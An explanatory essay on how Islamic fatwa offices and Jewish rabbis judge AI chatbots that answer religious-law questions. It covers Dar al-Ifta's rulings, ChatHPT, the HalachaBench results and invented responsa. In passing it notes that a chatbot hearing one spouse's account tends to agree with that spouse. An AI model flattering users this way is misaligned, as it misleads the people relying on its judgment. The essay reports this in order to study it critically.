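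Giving a fatwa is unusually serious because a fatwa claims to state God's law. Dar al-Ifta points to verses in which God gives a ruling, including one on the estate of a person who leaves no parents or children (4:176). It quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, who called muftis the heirs of the prophets, warned that they risk making mistakes, and repeated a saying that a mufti in effect signs on God's behalf. On this view, a mufti who gives a wrong fatwa misreports God's law.

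The office then lists the qualities a mufti must have, citing Ibn al-Salah, another thirteenth-century scholar. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim (an adult of sound mind) who is honest, upright in private and in public, insightful, vigilant, and capable of deriving rulings. People cannot rely on anyone who lacks these qualities, even a scholar learned enough to work out the law independently.

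Dar al-Ifta finds that AI applications fall well short of this standard. It says experience has shown that their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. It gives no examples, but the tests of Islamic law described above include many. It also says that the applications follow no sound method for deriving rulings, and that they cannot identify authoritative sources or assess the information users give them and the conclusions they reach.

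The last part of Dar al-Ifta's argument is that some rulings depend on local custom and change with it. For example, if a seller names a price but no currency, the buyer owes the currency normally used there at the time. Dar al-Ifta quotes al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, who wrote that applying a ruling after the custom behind it has changed shows ignorance of religion. A chatbot trained on law books spanning a thousand years can easily repeat an outdated ruling. Giving it a library of classical texts helps prevent invented quotations but might make this mistake more likely.

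Dar al-Ifta concludes that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible because no current application has a trained person's flexibility to consider time, place and circumstances. That reason would not apply to a future application that had this flexibility. The conditions for a mufti would still exclude it, however well it performed, because software cannot be a Muslim of upright character. The office does not say which reason would decide the matter if chatbots one day made fewer mistakes than muftis. This question will matter more as the models improve, and some already score around 90% on multiple-choice questions about hadith.

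### A narrower ruling on the Qur'an

In January 2026 Dar al-Ifta ruled that Muslims may not rely "independently or entirely" on Qur'an interpretations generated by applications such as ChatGPT, according to Middle East AI News. The article's headline, *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*, leaves out this qualification, which makes the ruling sound like a complete ban.

Dar al-Ifta gave reasons similar to those in the fatwa about fatwas. It objected that the models do not understand the text, that nobody can verify the accuracy of their output, and that no specialist supervises them. It added that they process material from many languages and schools of interpretation together, and that some of this material is distorted or comes from unqualified writers. It advised Muslims to consult recognised works of *tafsir* (Qur'anic commentary), qualified interpreters and established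 institutions instead.

The ruling forbids relying entirely on AI, which leaves many uses open. A reader might ask a chatbot about the verse on praying while drunk and then look it up in a commentary, where she will learn about the later ban on wine. She has not relied entirely on the AI. But if she reads only the chatbot's paraphrase and concludes that she may drink between prayers, she has done what the ruling forbids.

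Some of the objections are weaker against specialised tools than against ChatGPT. Ansari, for example, can search an encyclopedia of commentary, though no specialist reads its answers before the user sees them.

### The Grand Mufti on family disputes

In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, describes a husband who asks an AI system whether he is in the right, a wife who wants an immediate religious answer to a quarrel, and a teenager who consults a chatbot before talking to a parent or teacher. Each gets a reply in seconds. He observes that "certainty can be manufactured more quickly than knowledge can be acquired".

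‘Ayyad says a polished answer may overlook a difference between the schools of law, use an unsuitable analogy or misunderstand the circumstances. It may also combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. This last fault is hard to detect because each source could be genuine when checked individually.

A person who reads that a marriage is invalid, or that a divorce has taken effect, may act on it at once. If a husband types that he told his wife "you are divorced" during a row, a mufti would want to know, before answering, what he meant, whether he was too angry to know what he was saying, and whether he had said it before. Previous divorces matter because after a third the couple cannot remarry unless the wife has married another man and that marriage has ended. The husband may not know that these details are relevant, so he is unlikely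 to include them in his question.

‘Ayyad adds that a question about law may call for counselling or mediation instead of a ruling. He cites Quran 4:35, which tells families to appoint one arbiter from the husband's side and one from the wife's when a marriage is in danger. Each spouse then has someone to speak for them. A chatbot usually gets only one spouse's account, and its training makes it likely to agree with that spouse.

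Even so, ‘Ayyad does not want Muslims to avoid AI. He says it can help people find authentic sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholars' opinions, overcome language barriers and prepare a question for a scholar. Religious institutions may use it to organise their knowledge. A teenager who asks an AI about religion has not necessarily done anything wrong, if they consult a qualified person on serious matters. ‘Ayyad writes that telling people to stay away from the technology is not enough, and that scholars also need better ways to communicate, check AI-generated religious content and supervise its use.

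His strongest objection is that AI bears none of a mufti's responsibility for the answer, and making it more accurate would not change this. The table sorts the Egyptian objections by whether better software could resolve them.

| Objection | Could better software meet it? |
|---|---|
| Answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings | Largely, with trusted libraries and checks, though recent systems still make many errors |
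| No sound method for deriving rulings | In part; a program can divide an estate by fixed rules, but few questions are so regular |
| No grasp of the person, place and customs | In part; a chatbot can ask questions, but it usually has only the user's account |
| Not an accountable Muslim of good character | No |
| Does not bear a mufti's responsibility | No, though an institution could accept responsibility for its chatbot |

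### Turkey: a declaration and a proposed platform

The Istanbul meeting on 23 and 24 November 2026 brought together 100 representatives from 52 countries, including religious affairs ministers, national muftis and heads of fatwa councils, according to Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026). Besides AI, the final declaration dealt with Gaza, Muslim unity, support for converts and standards for halal food.

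Yeni Asya's *Haktan yana durun* (2026) reports the boards' observation that information technology was pushing Muslim societies towards a confusion of fatwas. The boards accepted AI applications as research tools but said that nobody should regard them as a fatwa authority. They said that taking fatwas from these applications is wrong because they lack the method for deriving rulings, knowledge of context and human responsibility. This statement is close to the Egyptian position and short enough for an imam to repeat at Friday prayers.

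The declaration also asked fatwa institutions to become more visible online and make their fatwas easier to find. That may do as much good as the warning about chatbots. When Jana tested ChatGPT on yoga, it twice answered that no ruling existed, although the institutions had published one. Rulings that are hard for people to find are often hard for a chatbot's search tool to find too, so publishing them clearly also improves chatbots' answers.

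Sabah's *Dijital kontrolsüzlük dini bilgiyi kirletiyor* (2026) reports that Diyanet's president, Safi Arpaguş, went further at the meeting, saying that uncontrolled digital media are polluting religious knowledge. He said that information has become easier to reach, but telling right from wrong remains a great problem. He wanted official religious authorities and fatwa boards to serve as safe harbours, and said there was an urgent need for trusted digital platforms offering sound religious information. He was particularly concerned about young people with doubts, whom he described as tested by deism and atheism.

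A trusted platform need not be a chatbot, and Diyanet already has a website. Diyanet's difficulty may be that many Turks know where to find its opinion but do not treat it as final. In *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, Selim Koru (2026) describes how Diyanet, which follows the Hanafi school, has been losing authority for about a century. Some Islamist thinkers taught that believers should interpret the Qur'an for themselves. In the 1950s the Süleymancı religious order told its followers not to pray behind Diyanet's imams. Since the 2000s preachers on YouTube have competed with state clerics and have often been more compelling. People would need a reason to prefer a new platform to these alternatives.

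### What Turkish searches show

Koru's main evidence is a Google Trends chart for the Turkish phrase *caiz mi* ("is it permitted?"), which people add to searches about topics such as shellfish, hair transplants, organ transplants, particular banks or cryptocurrency. Search interest rose from the mid-2000s and fell in the 2020s. Koru guesses that people are now taking these questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

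He may be right, but the chart is weak evidence for it. Google Trends shows a phrase's share of all searches, not the number of people asking. The share can fall because people search more for other things or type full sentences instead of two-word tags. Some people may have moved to video sites, and others may have stopped worrying about whether things are permitted, which would fit Koru's own view that Turkey is becoming less religious. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots cannot explain any decline before then.

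By the time chatbots arrived, Turks had spent well over a decade asking a machine private religious questions and choosing among the results. Koru describes people who knew they could ask Diyanet but saw its opinion as one of several valid ones. Jana writes that Muslims around the world increasingly ask chatbots questions once reserved for scholars, but offers this as background, not as a measured trend.

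People who find an answer on a website can see whose website it is. Readers can tell that IslamQA, which has a popular Turkish version, is a Saudi site, so a Turkish Hanafi can take that into account. A chatbot, however, may merge IslamQA's answer with Diyanet's and name neither source.

### Indonesia: an official chatbot that gives no official fatwas

Muhammadiyah, founded in 1912, runs schools, universities and hospitals across Indonesia. Its own council of scholars weighs the evidence and issues decisions rather than following a single school of law. The organisation collects the main decisions in a book called *Himpunan Putusan Tarjih* (HPT). The name ChatHPT combines ChatGPT with the book's abbreviation.

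Muhammadiyah's chatbot ChatHPT answers questions about Islam by referring to the organisation's official documents, according to *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT* (Sumiyati, 2026) on the Indonesian news site Viva. It covers worship, daily life and fatwas, according to *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) in Berita Harian, Singapore's Malay-language newspaper. Muhammadiyah had already built ChatMu, a chatbot for information about the organisation itself, but questions about worship or debt carry a greater risk of harm.

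The two reports illustrate the problem with the notice. Viva reported in its headline that the chatbot answers on the basis of official fatwas. Eight days later, Berita Harian reported below its headline that users must not regard the answers as official fatwas. Both statements can be true, because a council's scholars agree on the wording of a decision, whereas ChatHPT produces a new text about that decision each time somebody asks. But a user could easily take in only Viva's statement.

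A chatbot that draws on official documents can still rely on one that has been replaced. In 1968 Muhammadiyah's scholars classed the interest paid by state banks as doubtful, and in 2006 its council ruled that bank interest is usury, which Islam forbids. A chatbot that found only the 1968 decision could cite it accurately and still mislead a customer by telling her that the interest on her savings was merely doubtful. Chatbot makers need to mark which decisions have been replaced by later ones. Magisterium AI's answer on blessings for same-sex couples suggests that this step is easy to miss.

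Indonesia's religious affairs ministry takes a position close to Egypt's. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a reader's blog post on the site of the newspaper Republika, summarises remarks by Muchlis Hanafi, the ministry's director of Islamic information. Hanafi said that young people take easily to AI services that answer religious questions because they are used to getting information instantly, but that speed often comes at the expense of depth. He wanted them to learn how to judge what they read. He said that Islamic knowledge includes context, method and wisdom as well as texts, and that people who need a ruling or a fatwa must still go to scholars and institutions with authority.

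In Indonesia this advice points to several institutions. Muhammadiyah sometimes begins Ramadan on a different day from the government because it relies on astronomical calculation. A Muhammadiyah member who asks ChatGPT when to start fasting and a neighbour who follows the government may both get a correct answer and begin a day apart. A chatbot openly tied to one organisation handles this better than a general assistant that gives everyone the same date.

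### Assistants and warnings in the Gulf

Some Gulf authorities have offered the public automated religious guidance while trying to limit its scope. Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched a chatbot called Virtual Ifta in 2019 and at first limited it to questions about prayer. Saudi clerical authorities put a robot called Manara in the Grand Mosque in Mecca in Ramadan 2025. According to Middle East AI News, the robot answers in several languages from a database and can connect visitors to a senior cleric by video call for complex questions that the database does not cover.

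The video link lets the robot decline to answer a question and connect the visitor in Mecca to a scholar on the spot. Someone who is only told to ask a scholar, late at night in a foreign city, may have none to ask. The link is expensive because clerics must be available to take the calls, and it still depends on the robot recognising which questions are complex. A question about divorce can be complex even when it is short and sounds simple.

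The United Arab Emirates' fatwa council has focused on who may issue fatwas. In July 2026 it urged the public to seek them only from official national institutions and warned against websites, social media, anonymous accounts and unlicensed individuals (Ata, 2026, *UAE urges public to seek fatwas only from official authorities*). The message did not mention AI, but it would cover any chatbot that no official body runs, as well as learned scholars without a licence.

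### Whether a ban can reach private questions

People can ask a chatbot about a marriage without anyone knowing except the company that runs the service. Dar al-Ifta cannot prevent this, and its fatwa is advice that carries no penalty. The prohibition affects only people who want to know what Dar al-Ifta thinks, such as the habitual AI user whose question the fatwa answers. Koru's searchers, who compare several opinions and choose one, are less likely to stop because one of those opinions forbids using chatbots this way.

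People who stop asking chatbots for rulings also need another source. Dar al-Ifta launched FatwaPro, an app for Muslims abroad, in June 2022. Middle East AI News reports that its muftis have issued 6,740 fatwas, including 3,470 in 2024, or nine to ten a day that year. Most of its users are in the United States, Southeast Asia, Britain and the Gulf, and they write mainly in English and French. Dar al-Ifta answers many more questions from Egyptians by phone and in person. The chatbot Ansari had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. If even a small share of its users obeyed the fatwa and turned to FatwaPro, the app's muftis would need a lot of help.

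All three authorities allow AI for finding information and reject it for rulings. A believer who accepts this distinction may still find it hard to apply, because the same reply can serve as either. A woman who reads that most jurists allow a certain loan has received information, but if she then takes out the loan without asking anyone else, she has treated the reply as a ruling. She has to notice the difference herself, when she most wants the question settled.

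‘Ayyad's advice to use AI to prepare a question for a scholar is more useful than the prohibition alone because it gives the user a next step. A chatbot could support this by ending its reply to the man who said "you are divorced" with a list of what the mufti will need to know. General assistants could do this as easily as religious ones, but the decision would be up to their makers, whom no fatwa office controls.

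The fatwas may influence chatbot developers more than users. A developer who wants Muslim customers has a reason to follow what Dar al-Ifta or the Istanbul boards say, and their published reasons amount to a rough specification for a chatbot that knows the sources, asks about the user's circumstances, respects the schools of law and passes serious cases to a person. The authorities would gain from writing these requirements as an explicit specification.

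### Whether a notice can outweigh the name

ChatHPT's notice is accurate, and it corrects the mistaken belief that Muhammadiyah's scholars have approved the reply. But the name, the sponsor and the references to official documents all encourage that belief, and they stay in view for as long as the person uses the app. Vineet, who built the first GitaGPT, thought a disclaimer would do little against a bot that speaks as a god. ChatHPT's claim to authority is far smaller but better founded, because much of what it says is based on Muhammadiyah's rulings, and this makes its occasional errors harder to suspect.

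A chatbot that rewrites a decision by scholars can drop a condition for one reader and keep it for another, so it can't be defended as only passing on what scholars have decided, as the printed HPT does. That defence would be much stronger if the app displayed the council's own words, copied from a database as Fanar-Sadiq copies verses, and kept the model's explanation visibly separate. The notice could then apply only to the explanation. If no decision fits the question, the app could tell the user and offer to send the question to the council.

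The notice also affects who is to blame for an error. A hadith in the canonical collection of Abu Dawud places the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge on the person who gave it, so a believer who follows a mufti in good faith has some protection if the mufti was wrong. The AI researcher Ayu Purwarianti, whom Layli also cites, says the user is the first person responsible for using information from AI. If that is right, a believer who relies on a chatbot loses this protection, and she can learn this from a line saying "not an official fatwa" only if she already knows how fatwas work. An organisation that puts its name on the app could at least promise to correct wrong answers and tell the people who received them.

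### Protecting believers or protecting a monopoly

Fatwa offices have a stake in how chatbots are judged, because chatbots are a rival source of fatwas. Koru imagines an AI that reads the law better than a cleric could, and asks whether religious authority would then pass to the individual believer. He expects the clergy to argue that this is neither possible nor desirable, "but they would, wouldn't they?" Dar al-Ifta and Diyanet are state bodies. The Emirati council said that using authorised institutions helps to "protect the country", a reason that seems unrelated to a believer's worries about her prayers.

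Layli raises the opposite concern, that a digital platform under state supervision will filter its answers to suit government policy. Her post draws on a text by Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist movement that Indonesia banned in 2017, so she has her own reasons to distrust the state, but the concern does not depend on them. If Diyanet builds its platform, the government, which appoints Diyanet's president, will have an indirect say in the platform's answers, and a chatbot's omissions are harder to notice than a preacher's.

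The authorities reply that a fatwa is a trust and that somebody must answer for it. ‘Ayyad argues that a scholar has to understand the person asking the question, and a wrong answer about a divorce is harmful whether or not his office has a commercial interest. Researchers have measured errors that support much of what Dar al-Ifta says, whatever its motives. The ban also restricts the authorities' own software. Muhammadiyah could have let ChatHPT issue fatwas in its name but chose to disclaim them.

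These rules are better judged by whom they exclude. Dar al-Ifta's conditions concern learning and character, so they allow an independent scholar who meets them to give fatwas and exclude a badly trained official. This fits the aim of protecting believers. The Emirati rule requires a licence, so it excludes qualified scholars who lack one along with anonymous accounts. Licensing can protect the public, as it does in medicine, but only if the licensing body judges competence and does not screen for loyalty.

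Arpaguş's proposed platform would help a worried person, even one who ended up disagreeing with Diyanet, if it showed Diyanet's Hanafi ruling beside those of other schools, named the scholars responsible and recorded its corrections. If it offered only the official answer, it would protect Diyanet more than the believer, and judging by Koru's account of how Turks look for religious opinions, many of them would ask somewhere else.

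## Jewish law: HalachaBench and invented responsa

No office speaks for Jewish law the way Dar al-Ifta speaks for Egypt's state muftis, so rabbis and their communities decide for themselves how far to trust a chatbot. In November 2026, a project called HalachaBench published the results of testing language models on questions from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's exams for prospective rabbis. The best model scored almost 80 out of 100. A month later, a rabbi who uses AI nearly every day reported that it still refers him to responsa that do not exist.

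### An ordination exam without books

Israelis must pass the Chief Rabbinate's exams to apply for public jobs with religious authority, such as checking that restaurants follow Jewish dietary law, as Religion Watch's *Israeli court ruling adds momentum to women’s rabbinical activity in Orthodox Judaism* explains. Passing does not by itself make someone a rabbi. The first woman to pass one of the exams, on the laws of mourning, did so in June 2026 and needed to pass five more to be eligible for ordination, according to Israel National News' *After Supreme Court ruling* (2026).

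Two engineers built HalachaBench from 60 questions in five Rabbinate exam papers from the autumn 2026 sitting. The fullest account is by ברגר (2026), in *הבינה המלאכותית נבחנה במבחני הרבנות*, on the Israeli news site Kipa. The papers covered menstruation and marital relations, weddings, farming commandments that apply in the Land of Israel, ritual baths, and prayer and blessings. Each model answered every question three times, without books or the internet, to test its consistency. The engineers chose questions that the Rabbinate had published after the models' training ended, to rule out memorised answers. NEWSru.co.il's *Авторы проекта HalachaBench рассказали о том, как ИИ проходил экзамен на раввина* (2026) summarises a podcast in which they explained this choice.

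| Model | Maker | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 79.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 73.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 64.4 |
| Grok | xAI | about 22 to 23 |

Most of the models that anyone can download did much worse than the leaders. The engineers called a mark of almost 80 excellent even by human standards, but that is hard to judge without the marks of human candidates under the same scheme. NEWSru.co.il ran the story under the headline *Искусственный интеллект сдал экзамен на раввина* ("AI has passed the rabbi's exam", 2026). The engineers were more modest, saying that the models know a good deal of Jewish law and could become useful to rabbis, teachers and students, but that the experiment does not prove AI can rule on its own.

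The models did best on prayer and tithes, which have a more formal, almost mathematical structure. After giving a small portion to the priests, a farmer in Israel sets aside a tenth of the crop and then a tenth of what remains. For 100 kilos of oranges, that is about 10 kilos and then about 9. The year's place in a seven-year cycle determines what the farmer does with the second tenth.

The chatbots did worst on family purity, the laws that govern when a husband and wife may touch and sleep together. These questions are often about a stain, and the answer can depend on its size and colour, the fabric, and what the woman felt. She may have to show the cloth to a rabbi. Many people would rather not discuss this with a man they see every week in synagogue, so they may be especially tempted to ask a chatbot these questions.

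### Who wrote the marking guides

The autumn papers came without an official answer key, so the engineers had Claude Fable 5.1 write a marking guide for each question, listing the positions of the medieval authorities, the sources and the ruling that a full answer needed. Other models reviewed the guides, and the engineers checked about 2,000 of the sources against Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts. GPT-6 Astra then marked the answers. No rabbi looked at the guides or the marks. The engineers call the results preliminary and an intellectual exercise, and say that nobody should base a ruling on them.

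Without an answer key, a score measures agreement with the grading guide. Halakhic questions often have more than one accepted answer, and Ashkenazi and Sephardi Jews follow different rulings in much of daily life. If a guide requires the Ashkenazi answer, a model that gives the Sephardi one loses marks even though its answer is also accepted.

Fable had an advantage because it wrote the guides. If it left an opinion out of a guide, it would probably leave it out of its exam answer too, but it would lose no marks, and a rival that included the opinion would gain none. Suppose a tenth of the marks rewarded points that Fable habitually makes but a rabbi would not ask for. If Fable won all of those marks and GPT-6 Astra won half, Fable would gain five points on Astra, most of the 6.4-point gap between them. The Sefaria check could catch a guide that cited a nonexistent text, but not one that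 left out an important opinion or settled a dispute the wrong way. Even so, Fable lost a fifth of the marks under its own guides, so they must have contained a good deal that it could not produce in the exam.

Astra's double role as judge and contestant could create the opposite bias. Language models can favour their own writing, so Astra may have overmarked its own answers and perhaps those of GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI. In that case Fable's real lead is bigger than it looks. The engineers said on the podcast that they compared marks from different systems to avoid bias, although ברגר names only Astra as the judge. Because the two biases work against each other and their sizes are unknown, I would not read much into the order of the top four. But favouritism could hardly explain the 57-point gap between Fable and Grok.

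The lack of a rabbi casts more doubt on the level of the scores than on the ranking of the models. If Fable misunderstood a rule and Astra shared the mistake, every model that made the same mistake earned full marks. Shared mistakes are likely because the models learned from much the same texts. A rabbi could mark a sample of the answers in a few days, as people did for the tests of Islamic law. *A Benchmark for Biblical Literacy*, BibleBench's plan for a Christian test, calls for four models and a group of human scholars to mark every answer blind, and for both sets of scores to be published.

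The marking also seems to have favoured long answers. The engineers said that an older OpenAI model beat a newer one because it wrote more, and guessed that OpenAI had trained the newer one to be concise. If they meant Astra and Sol, the scores differed by only half a point, which is too little to need explaining. But a marking guide that lists sources and opinions does reward answers that mention everything, while someone asking about a dish wants to know whether they can serve it.

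Rabbi Avraham Stav called the project fascinating but wanted to know how the models would do with books and the internet. His point is fair, since a commercial chatbot can usually search. A closed-book exam is useful for finding out how often a model invents sources when it can't look anything up, but the scores don't show this. The Sefaria check covered the guides, so an answer with the right ruling and a made-up responsum could still have scored well unless Astra noticed.

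### An earlier exam, with an answer

Unlike HalachaBench, *LLM Semicha, Part I*, a blog post from early 2025 (*semicha* is rabbinic ordination), used a Rabbinate exam question with a published answer and had a person who knew the texts do the marking.

The question concerned mixtures. If a forbidden food gets lost among a much larger amount of permitted food, halakha often allows the whole mixture. An egg laid on a festival is an exception. Nobody may eat it until the next day, even if it is mixed with any number of other eggs. The candidate had to explain why. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, reasons that there is no need to rely on the mixture when one can wait. The Ran, a fourteenth-century Spanish rabbi, holds that the egg is too similar to the permitted eggs to disappear among them, since it will soon be permitted itself.

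Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3 out of 10. It had the general idea, but it attributed something like Rashi's reasoning to the Ran and cited a passage by the Rashba, another medieval rabbi, that the marker could not find. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0 because it based its answer on which food tasted stronger. DeepSeek R1 also scored 0 and cited a nonexistent comment in the Tosafot, the medieval glosses on the Talmud. Both o3-mini and R1 could search the internet, and both gave the wrong chapter of the Shulchan Aruch, the sixteenth-century code that most later rulings build on.

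These models are long out of date, and one part of one question is little evidence of how good they were. The method is more useful. A person who knows the sources noticed an invented gloss and a misattributed argument, which a model grading from a guide might have missed. The drawback is that a published answer may be in a model's training text, and a new exam has no answer key. Rabbis could write one, but that would take their time.

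### Responsa that nobody wrote

Rabbi Harel, who heads the Moriah Yeshiva, a religious-Zionist academy in Israel, told students that he spends 15 hours a day answering halakhic questions and regularly tests AI on them, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Может ли нейросеть заменить раввина?* (2026). (Reports give his first name as Aharon, Arel or Arele.) *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that AI had referred Harel to nonexistent responsa, with credible-looking book titles and references. He said that almost every time he asks a complex question, some of the reply is invented. He keeps using AI "because it gets half the things right".

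"Half" and "almost every time" are his impressions. He did not name the models, though he said the most advanced ones have the same fault. His experience is compatible with a score of 80, because exam questions cover standard material that many books discuss, while people bring a well-known rabbi the questions they could not find answered in a book. Harel blames the fault on the small number of halakhic questions compared with a field such as medicine. Kalai and colleagues give a similar explanation for why language models invent birthdays.

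A chatbot can easily invent a responsum by accident. A citation usually gives a collection, a part and a number, and the collections run to thousands of volumes. A model can name a real collection and a plausible number, and a reader who looks up the citation may find a responsum about something else. An invented responsum can also do more damage than a misquoted verse, because a later rabbi may rely on a lenient responsum by a respected posek in a case of real need. Lawyers have a similar problem with invented court cases.

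Checking whether a responsum exists has become easier since 1990, when the Responsa Project, a searchable library of rabbinic texts, went on sale to the public. In *לימוד תורה ובינה מלאכותית*, a paper on the Israeli Education Ministry's site, רכניץ counts it with writing and printing among the inventions that changed Torah study, because scholars no longer had to remember hundreds of books. A rabbi with such a library can catch most fakes in a minute. But a search will also find nothing for a real responsum from an obscure collection that nobody has digitised, and most people who ask a chatbot do not own such a library or think to use one.

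Some developers instead limit the sources a chatbot can use. כיכר השבת's *סכנה הלכתית ב-AI?* (2026), on a Haredi (strictly Orthodox) news site, describes a system that Asaf Lecht built on the rulings of one rabbi, Yehoshua Inbal, with retrieval to prevent invented rulings. For Inbal's followers, this also removes the problem of choosing between authorities. The model may still misread Inbal, as the Islamic chatbots with trusted libraries have misread their sources, and he may have given one family a ruling that he would not give another.

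The Israeli army has an AI rabbi too. In Ynet's *We tested the IDF's new AI rabbi on Jewish law*, reporters asked it a question and considered it a failure when it told them to consult the unit's rabbi. That may have been the best available answer, if the soldier could reach the rabbi. They then asked what a soldier should do if a female paramedic falls asleep beside him in an armoured vehicle in Gaza. The system cited the Military Rabbinate's guide, which forbids a man and a woman to be alone together in a closed private space, even in the field. Whether that rule applies depends on who else is in the vehicle, and armoured vehicles usually have a crew.

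### Harel's four kinds of work

Harel divides halakhic work into four kinds and gives AI a different role in each. The table applies his categories to wearing a smartwatch on the Sabbath.

| Kind of work | Smartwatch example | What Harel would let AI do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | What have rabbis written about electrical devices on the Sabbath? | Find and clarify sources, if someone checks them in the books |
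| Deciding between opinions | Some rabbis treat using electricity as a biblical offence and others as a lesser one. Which view governs? | Nothing |
| Applying the law | May a woman with a heart condition wear a watch that alerts her doctor? | Suggest a starting point |
| Making new rulings | What is the law for a sensor that no earlier authority had seen? | Suggest a starting point |

In Кенер (2026), *ИИ знает Галаху*, a rabbi describes a question from that week that the Shulchan Aruch does not explicitly discuss. AI gave him a useful lead, which he followed through the earlier and later authorities before consulting another rabbi. He calls AI a decent starting point from which the posek must continue alone.

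Harel gives AI the most freedom in finding sources, the task in which it invented responsa for him. This is reasonable for a rabbi, who can look up a responsum to see whether it exists but can't look up whether a model weighed two authorities badly. It is much less reasonable for the people who bring him questions, because they can't do the checking that his permission depends on.

The distinction between information and decision is also less clear than it appears in the table. A model that finds five lenient opinions and misses three strict ones has come close to deciding the question, even if all five are genuine. Harel's habit of asking a second rabbi is some protection against this.

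How a rule of Jewish law applies depends partly on the person asking. In his column *AI Paskening Halacha*, Raskin, a Chabad rabbi in Petach Tikvah, writes that a rabbi must know whether the question comes before or after the act, whether there is a pressing need, and how observant the questioner is. A rabbi might tell a cook not to prepare a dish in a certain way but allow her to serve it if she already has and the guests are at the door. A chatbot could ask about the guests, but Raskin doubts that it can judge the person asking.

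### Whether a ruling needs fear

Harel would also object to a model that never made a mistake. He expects a posek to have a tradition received from teachers, an understanding of real life, humility and reverence for Heaven, and he believes that God helps rabbis to rule correctly. "Even when AI no longer lies, it will not have reverence for Heaven," he said. When people bring him a question, he is afraid of telling them something wrong, and he considers that fear part of ruling.

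Part of Harel's position concerns behaviour. A frightened rabbi rereads the source, asks another question, rings a colleague or admits that he doesn't know. Developers can imitate some of that without any feeling behind it, for instance by penalising wrong answers more heavily than refusals, though the tests on Islamic law suggest they are not yet good at it. The rest concerns who may rule. Better software cannot meet that requirement, much as it cannot meet Dar al-Ifta's requirement that a mufti be an upright Muslim. A weakness in Harel's position is that questioners cannot see a rabbi's fear, so people still consult and follow a rabbi who has stopped worrying.

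Harel began his lesson with two articles from *Techumin*, an Israeli journal of halakha and modern life. One rejects the idea of AI as a halakhic authority, and the other leaves room for it because of what the technology may become able to do. By Harel's account, both agree that nobody should rely on AI for rulings now. The journal's July 2026 volume also has a debate about AI in rabbinical courts, according to הכט (2026), in *תחומין כרך מ"ו*. The stakes are higher there because Israel's rabbinical courts decide whether Jewish couples are divorced.

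Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli writer on philosophy and halakha, compares resistance to AI rulings with the fear of self-driving cars and attributes much of it to phobia in a column on his website, *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*. He sees no objection in principle to relying on software once it is expert enough, except as a replacement for a body with formal authority such as the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, which no longer sits. If Abraham is right, people follow a posek (a rabbi who rules on halakha) for much the same reason that they follow a good doctor, and they would have reason to follow a more reliable adviser even if it felt nothing. His site offers an AI assistant trained on his writings and lectures.

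A reader put an objection to him, recorded in אברהם, in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, from the principle that the law "is not in heaven". In the Talmudic story behind it, a voice from heaven sides with one rabbi in a dispute and the majority overrules it, because God has given the law to human beings to interpret. If a rabbi's honest judgment counts even when it misses the objective truth, a machine that comes closer to the truth has not thereby earned the right to decide. I think this is the best argument against Abraham,

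 though it applies to deciding between opinions and has little force against using a machine to find out what the opinions are.

The Conservative movement, which is more liberal than Orthodoxy, reached a middle position before ChatGPT existed. In June 2019 its law committee voted 18 to 0 for a responsum by Nevins (2019), *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, which dealt mainly with machines that act in the world. It concludes, according to Nevins's summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, that machines may help people make momentous decisions but a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death.

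### From bans to study partners

Some communities have banned AI altogether. The Skver Hasidic movement did so after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, calling AI a "window into heresy", according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), which summarises a Times of Israel report. Yet in an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two-thirds asked it halakhic questions. An informal survey probably attracts people who already use AI, so the true shares may be much lower, but the bans have clearly not stopped everyone from using it.

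They are also hard to enforce. A customer in Brooklyn asked the Technology Awareness Group, which filters phones for strictly Orthodox Jews, to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. Baruch Kahana, who has done this work for ten years, had never received such a request. The group's founder, Nechemia Gottlieb, admits that the group cannot yet control these tools effectively, and he sees them as a spiritual test. A filter can block a chatbot's website, but it is harder to block an assistant inside an app that the community already allows.

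By contrast, representatives of Chabad, a Hasidic movement known for outreach, asked Moshe Koppel in 2025 to build a chatbot based on Jewish sources. Koppel is a professor who heads the non-profit Dicta, and the resulting chatbot is called Rav Dicta. *Rav* means rabbi, which implies authority, but Koppel says the tool is mainly for study and should not replace a living rabbi.

In July 2026 the Zomet Institute, which works on halakha and technology, finished its first course on the subject for religious-Zionist and Haredi rabbis (עמר, 2026, *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI?*).

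The use of AI as a study aid also has critics. *Helping hand or bad tutor?* (Rocker, 2026) describes a mock trial of ChatGPT held by rabbis at the London School of Jewish Studies. Raphael Zarum, prosecuting, complained of authentic-sounding but inaccurate sources, and of students who take the answer and skip the work of reaching it. "There is no Shechinah on that screen," he said, meaning the divine presence that is said to rest on two Jews who study together. Harris Bor, defending, compared AI to a knife, which is dangerous but also chops carrots. He recalled that some sages once likened writing down the oral law to burning the Torah. The audience acquitted ChatGPT by 57 votes to 47.

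## Courts: invented case law in filings and judges' orders

Invented cases reach the courts, and some have ended up in judges' own orders, even though a court decision is easier to look up than a responsum. Courts number their decisions, many of them are free online, and the other side usually has a lawyer with a motive to check the citations. Judges can also fine a lawyer who cites a case that does not exist.

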